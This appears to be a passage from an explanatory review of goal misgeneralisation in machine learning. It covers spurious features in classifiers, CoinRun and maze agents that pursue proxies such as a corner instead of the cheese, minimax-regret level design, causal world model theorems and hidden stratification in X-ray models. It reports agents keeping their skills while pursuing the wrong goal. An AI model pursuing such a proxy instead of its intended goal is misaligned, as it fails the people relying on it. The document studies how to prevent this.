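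By this reasoning, more data of the same kind helps only if the shortcut sometimes fails. If the shortcut is always right in training, the longer rule can't fit the data any better, however much data there is. That would fit the CoinRun agents, which trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end.

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, though, because classifiers also rely on misleading features when the reliable feature is just as simple and always right.

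### Geometric skew

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) tries to explain those cases. Its running example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels when most cows in the training data stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it is correlated with the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere.

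They made the task as easy as they could. The animal's shape identifies it perfectly, and a straight boundary on shape is enough. The background takes only two values and is sometimes wrong. Within each class, it has no connection with the shape. The classifier adds up weighted features,

h = w_inv · x_inv + w_sp · x_sp

and answers "cow" if h is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Here x_inv is the reliable feature (the shape) and x_sp is the background, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand.

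Given unlimited time, gradient descent on such a task approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This classifier has the smallest weights for which h is at least 1 for every cow and at most −1 for every camel. In the simplest version of the task, every cow has x_inv = 1 and every camel has x_inv = −1. The max-margin classifier then ignores the background completely, even if 99% of the cows are on grass, because its boundary depends only on the positions of the examples, not on how many there are at each position. It is therefore puzzling that real classifiers use the background.

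Which category is learned depends on how hard the examples are. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more handwritten digits or small photographs. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. Some of the many cows on grass will barely look like cows, but the few cows on sand probably won't include any that are so hard to recognize.

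An invented example shows what follows. Suppose that the hardest cow on grass has x_inv = 0.5, the hardest cow on sand has x_inv = 2, and the camels mirror them. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 2 to bring the hardest cow up to 1. A classifier with weights of 0.8 on shape and 0.6 on background also reaches 1 for both cows:

grass: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1

sand: 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1

The overall size of these weights is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, half of what the shape-only classifier needs, so this is the max-margin solution. It classifies every training example correctly. But if the hard cow is on sand, the sum becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier labels it a camel.

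Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority examples by shape alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. In the simplified form of their theorem,

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

When the minority group almost disappears, r approaches 0 and the lower bound on w_sp approaches 1, which is large enough for a change of background to reverse the answer. When the minority examples are as hard to separate as the whole set, r is 1 and w_sp can't be above 0. Between these extremes the bounds are loose. In the cow example, r is 0.25 and the bounds only place w_sp between 0 and 3.

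The strength of the background signal also matters. If the background takes the values ±0.1 instead of ±1, then by the same calculation it contributes only 0.04 to the sum for the hardest cow, instead of 0.6. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) identifies this as a general bias of max-margin classifiers towards directions in which the data vary a lot. Whitening removes the bias by rescaling the data so that they vary equally in all directions.

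### Statistical skew

In the version of the task where all cows are equally easy to classify, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But gradient descent approaches that classifier so slowly that a real training run ends while the model still uses the background. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause a statistical skew because the number of examples matters here.

At the first training step, the classifier is equally wrong about every example, so each example changes the weights by the same amount. If a share p of the animals stand on their usual background, the background weight grows by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for every 1 that the shape weight grows. With p = 0.9, the background gets 0.8 times as much weight as the shape. After that, each example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it, so later steps can correct the weights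 less and less.

For this version they solve the equations exactly. After training time t, using a loss that falls exponentially with the margin,

w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

From these equations one can work out the background weight as a fraction of the shape weight:

| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
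| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The fraction falls, but the background weight never does. With p = 0.9, the background weight rises and levels off at about 1.1, while the shape weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. Gradient descent therefore makes the background less important relative to the shape, but never unlearns it.

A fraction of 0.17 would cause mistakes in this task only if the background signal became about six times as strong. On harder examples, where the shape signal is weaker, the same fraction could be enough to cause mistakes.

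*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of neural network training, the network at first learns a spurious feature faster than the reliable one if the spurious feature is common and strong enough. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that examples a network already classifies well produce almost no gradient, so training on them does little to make the network learn another feature.

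The training algorithm also affects which category is learned. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer algorithm, on handwritten digits with an added pixel that helps predict the label. Stochastic gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, while Muon learns both features at once. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and stochastic gradient descent learned the digits better. When the pixel was bright, stochastic gradient descent concentrated on it instead, and Muon did better. An inductive bias that helps on one dataset can therefore hurt on another that differs only in the brightness of a pixel.

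### Separating the two skews

Real datasets usually have both skews. Nagarajan and colleagues separated them by copying examples, which changes the counts but not the geometry. They first made two versions of every image in a set, one with a matching spurious feature and one with a mismatching one, so that neither skew was present. They then copied the matching images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. For both digits and small photographs, networks trained on the enlarged set lost more accuracy when the feature changed than networks trained on the balanced set, and only the statistical skew could explain the difference. In the photograph experiment, even the network trained on the balanced set was somewhat vulnerable, and the researchers suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

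They demonstrated the geometric skew on a table of health data, with the task of sorting people into two levels of obesity. In the full data, using public transport had almost no connection with the label. A max-margin classifier gave it 0.008 of the total weight and classified every test case correctly. They then picked a biased training set in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. Its weight rose to 0.12 of the total. Accuracy was 99.5% on test cases where transport agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed, although the other features were still enough to classify everyone. Slow training can't explain the errors, because this was the max-margin classifier itself.

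Showing the minority examples more often removes the statistical skew but not the geometric skew, because repeating easy cases doesn't add any hard ones. The theory implies that linear classifiers don't fail on these easy tasks once both skews are gone. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other kinds of failure in harder tasks and deeper networks.

### What a yellow line looks like to an agent

Researchers know the two candidate features in the cow example, but with agents that learn from pixels they have to guess, and their guesses may not match how the network divides up the picture. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow line. It then chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to have learned colour instead of shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested that explanation with their 1,000-odd agents.

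They used small five-by-five mazes without dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents for each experiment. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting values and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated an agent that chose an object 80% of the time as fully preferring it.

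Most agents trained on the yellow line preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. This is strange if the agents had learned either "yellow things" or "lines", because the red and green lines are both lines and neither is yellow.

The proposed explanation is that the agent receives each picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so a yellow line shows up in both of those channels, and an agent can learn to find it using either. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks just like the original target. An agent that relies on the red channel can hardly see the green line, so it goes to the gem. The task doesn't determine which channel an agent uses, and the choice can change with the random seed.

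The backgrounds also affected the choice. The original mazes have textured backgrounds whose colours are spread unevenly across the red, green and blue channels. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the backgrounds black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike, and agents choosing between a red and a green line split roughly evenly.

The channel explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line, then the red line, then the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both shape and colour. Shape must also matter within a channel, because a yellow gem is visible in the green channel too, yet agents that apparently relied on that channel chose the green line.

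In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralisation. When the agents were then offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the line and half for the gem. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel and differ only in shape there. The researchers say they can't explain the result.

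They also trained 512 agents on a white line, again varying only the seed, to look for rare behaviour. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had single-channel colours. With only a handful of agents, they would probably have missed both.

### How earlier goals persist

Brown and Young trained agents on many different objects, and often on two in succession. An agent starts its second task with a network already trained on the first, and what it learned first may influence which of the possible categories it learns next.

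In Brown and Young's eight-by-eight mazes, each cell is a wall with probability 0.2. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for every other step, and an episode ends after 200 steps. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible objects. They trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then trained separate copies of every agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red and black objects. Their main analysis uses the resulting 108 agents, 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage. They also trained 190 other agents, most of them with a worthless distractor object in the maze, for a total of 298.

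For the test they added green and two new shapes, which makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. They gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The chance that an agent picks object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

These scores predicted 89.73% of held-out choices, excluding near-ties. They could not have done so if agents had often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

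The researchers averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature to find out what drove the rankings. After one stage of training, shape usually counted for more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on a red diamond went for red things and showed little preference for diamonds, whereas an agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things.

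Agents often kept their first goal after the second stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. The average over all two-stage agents showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned little about the new one. For example, an agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. The first agent could already reach the cross by going for red, so it didn't need to learn about shape. Psychologists call the same effect in animals "blocking". Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably when they shared a feature, but it made little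 difference when they didn't.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

Each object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The ten changing numbers form a vector w. A fixed matrix S, the same for all agents, determines how strongly each feature responds to training and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The value of an object is

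v = φ · Sw

and the chance that the agent goes to it, when the alternative is reaching nothing, is P = 1/(1 + e^−v). The simulated training then adjusts w, a little at a time, to increase

J = P + τh(P)

Here h(P) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when P is one half. This term keeps the simulated agent from becoming completely certain of reaching its goal, and τ sets how strong the effect is. The slope of J with respect to w works out as

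(1 − τv) × P(1 − P) × Sᵀφ

This becomes zero when v reaches 1/τ, so training stops there. With the fitted τ of about 0.7, the agent then has roughly an 81% chance of going to its goal. Every change to w is in the direction Sᵀφ, which depends only on the current goal. If training runs until it stops, the new numbers are

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The part in square brackets is the difference between the value the goal already has and the value it needs, suitably scaled. If earlier training has made the goal valuable, w hardly changes, which is how the model reproduces blocking.

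We can check this with the matrix that Brown and Young fitted. The table below applies the formula to a red cross and a red diamond, starting from w = 0 for simplicity. A goal is fully learned when the values of its colour and shape add up to 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
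| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The first two rows reproduce the exception, since the cross outweighs red but the diamond doesn't. In the third row, the cross ends up with a value of 0.25 instead of 0.67, because red already accounted for most of the value. The last row has the same two goals in the opposite order, and the cross keeps more than twice as much value.

The full model has 57 adjustable settings for all 298 agents together. Brown and Young measured its error as the mismatch between the predicted and actual shares of each outcome, where 0 would be perfect:

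| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Uses only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Uses both stages but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

The last row shows the best result possible for any model that adds up feature values, and the full model closes almost 90% of the gap between uniform guessing and that result. In 87.7% of cases that were not near-ties, it correctly picked the object an agent would reach more often. That figure drops to 79.0% when episodes that ended without reaching either object are excluded. (The 89.73% above comes from scores fitted to each agent's own choices, which is an easier task.) The model also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. With settings fitted only to one-stage agents, it predicted two-stage agents with an error of 0.185,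 about half that of uniform guessing.

The evidence for order effects in the model is much weaker. Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, but leaving out only the order of the stages makes almost no difference. Brown and Young accept that order accounts for a small part of the overall variation and that their model may not describe it fully. The model also adds the values of colour and shape, so it could not represent an agent that pursues red crosses but not other red things or other crosses. All the agents had the same type of network and were trained with the same algorithm, in one kind of maze, in at most two stages.

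Each training history also had only one agent. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories make up for this, which is reasonable for averages such as the overall strength of the cross. Their argument is less convincing for individual agents, given how much the random seed alone changed the preferences of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents.

### Colour or shape?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of their agents' choices to colour channels, while Brown and Young find that shape usually matters more, but the two studies used different colours and shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's yellow line appears in two channels, so an agent can find it by colour in two ways, and the seed can affect which one it uses. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel, which removes that ambiguity. Their shapes also differ in how strongly they influence choices. If Brown and Young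 had used only red diamonds, they would have concluded that colour matters more.

The two studies also use different mazes, networks, image sizes and backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the background could change the result even when the objects stayed the same. Neither study varies these things one at a time, so it isn't possible to say which of them accounts for the disagreement. Neither result justifies a general rule that agents learn colour or that they learn shape. Brown and Young's fitted matrix ranks the cross, plus and ring above red and blue, but red and blue above the diamond, so it doesn't contain such a rule either.

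## How much variety does training need, and of what kind?

Inductive bias determines which of two rules a model learns only when both rules fit the training levels. Designers can rarely predict that bias, but they can often add levels where one of the rules fails.

Adding more levels of the same kind does not help. In the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the obstacles varied from level to level but the coin's position did not, so the agents learned to handle new obstacles but not new coin positions.

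### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place during training. They measured how often agents died or got stuck on the training levels, and how often agents reached the end without the coin on levels with randomly placed coins. The second kind of failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. They tested no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller share might also have helped. Although 2% is a small share, it amounts to 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels.

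The maze experiment varied how far the cheese moved instead of how often. During training, the cheese was at a random spot within a region in the upper right corner, and the region ranged from size 1 to size 16. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere. Agents did better in the test as the training region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because "go to the corner" is already a poor rule in a region of moderate size. In a region five cells wide, for example, the corner is only one of 25 cells. A likely explanation is that moving the cheese rules out that proxy but not "go to the top right, then look for the cheese", which earns full reward in every training level, however many there are. The network that Mini and colleagues studied, which was trained with a five-by-five region, behaved roughly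 like this. In CoinRun, the random coins could be anywhere the agent could reach, which made every rule based on location unreliable. The two games differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but it seems to matter which proxies the added levels rule out, as well as how many levels there are.

### Distinguishing levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues classify levels by whether they distinguish a true goal, which the reward measures, from a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C.

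The words "at least one" matter because an agent heading for the corner may happen to cross the cheese on its way. Training on a distinguishing level can therefore penalise the proxy, but isn't guaranteed to. A level can also look different without distinguishing the goals. If walls seal off the cheese, every policy gets no reward wherever the cheese is, so the agent learns nothing about which goal is right.

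The quantities that matter are then α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β, their share in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

### Why rare levels may not count

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward over the training levels. No real training run reaches the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a policy as trained if its average is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their Theorem 1 is:

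If α ≤ ε, then there is a policy that counts as trained, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls short of the best true reward there by more than βC.

The proof uses a policy that is best for the proxy in every level and bad for the true goal in every distinguishing level. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the total, so the policy's average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance if α is no larger than ε.

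Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%. A cheese-seeker earns 1 in every level, while a corner-seeker earns 1 in the ordinary levels and 0 in the distinguishing ones. The corner-seeker's average in training is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The corner-seeker counts as trained because its training score of 0.99 is above the 0.98 threshold, but it can still fail almost completely in deployment. If 90% of the levels there are distinguishing, its average score is 0.10.

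Raising α above ε does not immediately make the agent safe. With α at 10% and the same tolerance, a pure corner-seeker averages 0.90 and fails, but an agent that ignores the cheese in one-fifth of the distinguishing levels averages 0.98 and still passes. In general, a trained agent can get up to a fraction ε/α of the distinguishing levels completely wrong and still pass.

Theorem 1 proves only that a proxy-seeking policy can count as trained. Whether training finds that policy depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out. Designers also do not know the value of ε in a real training run, so they cannot use the theorem to calculate how many distinguishing levels they need.

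### Training against the worst case

An average gives rare levels little weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead favour minimising the largest regret, where regret is the reward that the best possible policy would earn in a level minus what the actual policy earns. This is like a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the mixture of levels that gives that policy the most regret. The best policy is the one for which this regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage described this rule, minimax regret, in 1951.

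Against a corner-seeker, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, and the regret would be 1, even though these made up only 1% of the original training levels.

Theorem 2 is that any policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever mixture of the same levels deployment brings. This follows in three steps:

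1. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and has no regret anywhere. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε against any mixture the adversary could choose.
3. The deployment mixture is one that the adversary could have chosen.

With a tolerance of 2% and a best possible reward of 1, a policy trained this way earns at least 0.98 in deployment. The corner-seeker earned 0.10 after ordinary training with the same tolerance. If the adversary finds only a mixture within η of the worst, the maximum shortfall rises from ε to ε + η. The converse of Theorem 2 also holds, so a policy that is within ε of the best for every mixture must have near-minimal worst-case regret.

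Minimising regret works better here than training on the levels with the lowest reward. An adversary that selects for low reward can pick mazes where the cheese is walled off and no policy can earn anything. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this approach, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the levels the adversary collected for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels. An adversary that selects for high regret would not favour sealed mazes, because the best possible reward in them is zero, which makes the regret zero too.

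The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything about its level. For example, two levels might look identical but have the cheese behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent may open only one door. The best it can do is choose at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in each level. Since no training can push the worst case below 0.5, the agent has no incentive to get its regret below 0.5 in ordinary mazes either, even though it could reach zero there. The guarantee then limits the shortfall in those mazes only to ε + 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement of the minimax rule that would deal with this.

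### Three gridworlds

To test the theory, they built three games in 13-by-13 mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, plus 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested all the agents on distinguishing levels. The baseline was domain randomisation, which here means drawing every batch of training levels from the same fixed mixture. The last column of the table gives the share at which the baseline agents learned the intended goal.

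| Game | Reward | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching cheese | Going to the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they went to the corner, took the dish or hoarded keys, so they had kept their skill but learned the wrong goal.

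These percentages are specific to their set-ups. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun would not have been enough for domain randomisation in the corner maze. In the dish game, the agents received the maze as a stack of grids, one marking the cheese and six marking the dish. The researchers had repeated the dish to bias the agents towards it. When they used a single grid for the dish, even the baseline agents were fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels, and adding more copies made those agents much more likely to go for the dish. The amount of variety an agent needs therefore depends on how strongly its inductive bias favours the proxy.

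Longer training can partly make up for a shortage of distinguishing levels. When 0.1% of levels in the dish game were distinguishing, the baseline agents gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1 if longer training makes the tolerance smaller. The extra steps helped less as the share of distinguishing levels fell, and 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

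### How the regret-based methods find rare levels

No real adversary can search every mixture of levels, so the unsupervised environment design methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximate that search with a store of 4,096 levels.

At each step, robust prioritised level replay either draws new levels from the ordinary training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret, or it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. Once an agent can reliably reach the corner, its regret in an ordinary level is close to zero. But in a maze where the cheese is 20 steps from the start and off the route to the corner, the best possible reward is about 0.98 after a small discount for time, and an agent that heads for the corner earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.98. That level stays in the store, and the agent keeps training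 on it until it learns to get the cheese.

The second method, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels at random, for example by adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point. It keeps the edited versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, and never changed the number of keys or chests. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a distinguishing level it had already stored, but it could not turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

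Both methods require a value for the best possible reward in a level. The researchers tried using the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level, which is the practical option, and calculating the true maximum. The calculation involves finding the shortest path in the cheese games and checking 21,600 possible collecting orders in keys and chests. It stands in for a better estimator than researchers currently have for most environments.

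In the corner maze, every regret-based method trained agents to pursue the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomisation needed 10%. ACCEL with the calculated maximum was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with estimated maxima was the weakest regret-based method overall. The regret-based runs took about twice as long as the baseline runs because they also had to play some levels only to estimate regret.

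Every method except the strongest still failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, because a program cannot keep a level it has never drawn. The results therefore fell short of Theorem 2, in which the original share of these levels makes no difference. When the researchers placed the cheese at each of 122 positions in one maze, even some successfully trained agents failed at a few of them.

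### Where the search failed

In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL with estimated maxima did worse than plain domain randomisation because it estimated the best possible reward poorly. Levels with ten keys and only three chests offer few chances to open a chest by luck, so an agent that hoards keys may never earn a high reward on these levels.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent could open all three chests in such a level but has never opened more than one, and now opens one on average. Its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0. In a familiar level with three keys and ten chests, it once opened three and now averages 2.5, so its estimated regret is 0.5. The program therefore keeps the familiar level and discards the one that would have corrected the agent. ACCEL then fills the store with variations on the wrong levels, which is probably why it went further astray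 than level replay did.

This weakness is most likely to appear when the agent makes its mistake most consistently. If the agent never does the right thing in a level, even by accident, its record contains no evidence that it could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second policy to find out how much reward a level offers, or using a value network's predictions.

### What designers still have to supply

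The main attraction of the regret-based methods is that they don't require anyone to know the proxy in advance. Nobody had to specify that corners were the problem. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the methods rest on two assumptions.

Training must be able to reach distinguishing levels. When the share of these levels was zero and the edits could not move the cheese, no regret-based method could help. A version of ACCEL whose edits moved the cheese to random places filled its store with distinguishing levels even at a share of zero, but someone had to think of the cheese's position as something that might change in order to write that edit. Theorem 2 covers every mixture of levels in the chosen space, but nothing outside it. If designers never consider that a coin could be halfway along a level, the adversary cannot put one there. When no distinguishing level is available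 before deployment, the researchers refer to other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help.

Partial coverage is sometimes enough. In a further experiment, the distinguishing levels in the corner maze had cheese only in a limited region around the corner. The regret-based methods still trained more on these levels, and in some cases the agents learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did poorly at every region size.

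The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels, which are unusual by definition. Designers are most likely to have overlooked unusual situations when they wrote the reward. If the reward is faulty, an adversary that searches for high regret would train the agent more on the levels where the reward is wrong.

### What must an agent learn to cope with every change?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that can cope with a very large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

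A causal model describes which things affect which others, and how strongly. It therefore contains more than a record of what usually occurs together, which might show that cows usually stand on grass. A causal model would also predict that moving a cow to a beach changes the ground under it but not the animal.

The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. An agent that keeps its reward high despite disturbances must take into account whatever directly affects the reward, whatever affects those things, and so on through all the earlier causes.

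Richens and Everitt's proof uses the points at which an agent changes its decision. As an invented example, suppose that an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella before it can see the weather. It earns 1 for carrying one in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter announces that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is

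q + (1 − q)r

An ideal agent starts carrying the umbrella when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then r must be 0.2. The experimenter then forces clouds to appear and repeats the procedure, and the agent switches at q = 1/6. By the same equation, the chance of rain with forced clouds is 0.4. The agent's choices therefore show that clouds affect rain and by how much.

The full theorem applies this idea to every variable that influences the reward, including variables the agent cannot observe. It has several conditions:

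- The agent must do well after every "local intervention" on those variables and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here it would also need if it had to detect the change itself.
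- The agent's decision does not alter the part of the environment that determines its reward. A label that a classifier assigns to a photograph satisfies this, but a move in a maze does not.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If carrying an umbrella were always best, an agent could do so without any knowledge of rain.
- The environment is not one of a vanishingly small set of finely balanced exceptions. In one such exception, a variable changes the spread of the reward but never its average, so the agent's decisions cannot reveal it.

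If the agent's regret is zero, its policies determine the causal model exactly. If the regret is small, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient to find policies with low regret after such changes.

The first condition is very demanding. No training programme in this section comes close to varying everything that affects the reward. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes still requires some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish how much.

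Given enough labelled examples from one distribution, a classifier can learn exactly how often each feature accompanies each label. In general, more examples of the same kind still don't determine whether the label causes the feature or the feature causes the label, and a classifier needs to get this right to cope with changes to either. It needs further assumptions or data from changed settings, where even unlabelled examples can help in principle. Adding more labelled examples from one distribution is the supervised counterpart of training on CoinRun's 100,000 levels with the coin in one place.

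According to the theorem, an agent needs the right causal knowledge to be robust to all these changes, but an agent with that knowledge may still pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal. Richens and Everitt point out that a causal model helps an agent maximise any reward defined on the same variables. The same model would help an agent whether it seeks the cheese or the corner.

### Later extensions

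Most of the agents discussed so far don't meet the condition that their decisions leave the environment unchanged. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result without this condition. It covers cases such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms the products it handles. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which change has occurred. Such an agent can learn about the change only from its own experience, so any information it has about the changed environment must be in its memory.

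Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead of the environment. Their agent lives in one fixed environment and receives goals with up to n stages, such as "reach this state, then that one". For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P of each transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

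√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has a probability of one half and an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.24 when goals have up to 11 stages and 0.07 when they have up to 101. Longer goals thus require a more accurate model of the environment, while an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need a model.

The proof needs only n well-chosen goals, not all possible ones. Each goal gives the agent two alternatives, and the agent's choice reveals which is more likely to succeed. In a small simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance was good. The worst-case condition may therefore be stricter than necessary.

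These theorems show that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists questions that mathematicians could help answer, including how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its goals and beliefs.

Richens and colleagues also compare variety in goals with variety in environments. An agent that can achieve any goal in a fixed environment needs to know what follows from each action, but if two things always change together, it doesn't need to know which causes the other. An agent that has to cope with changes to the environment does need to know this, because a change may affect one but not the other. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, and training on many goals in one unchanging environment may never provide the extra knowledge.

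## What goes wrong when one category covers cases that need different treatment?

Varied training can still leave a system with a category that is too coarse. A classifier may see thousands of examples of every kind of case, but if they all carry the same label, training rewards it only for getting that label right. Its test score largely reflects the most common kind of case, so the score is a poor guide to how the classifier will perform where another kind is common.

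### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The usual treatment for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a neural network that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions. The network's training labels recorded a pneumothorax but not whether the patient had a drain. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

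| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.87 | not given |

AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

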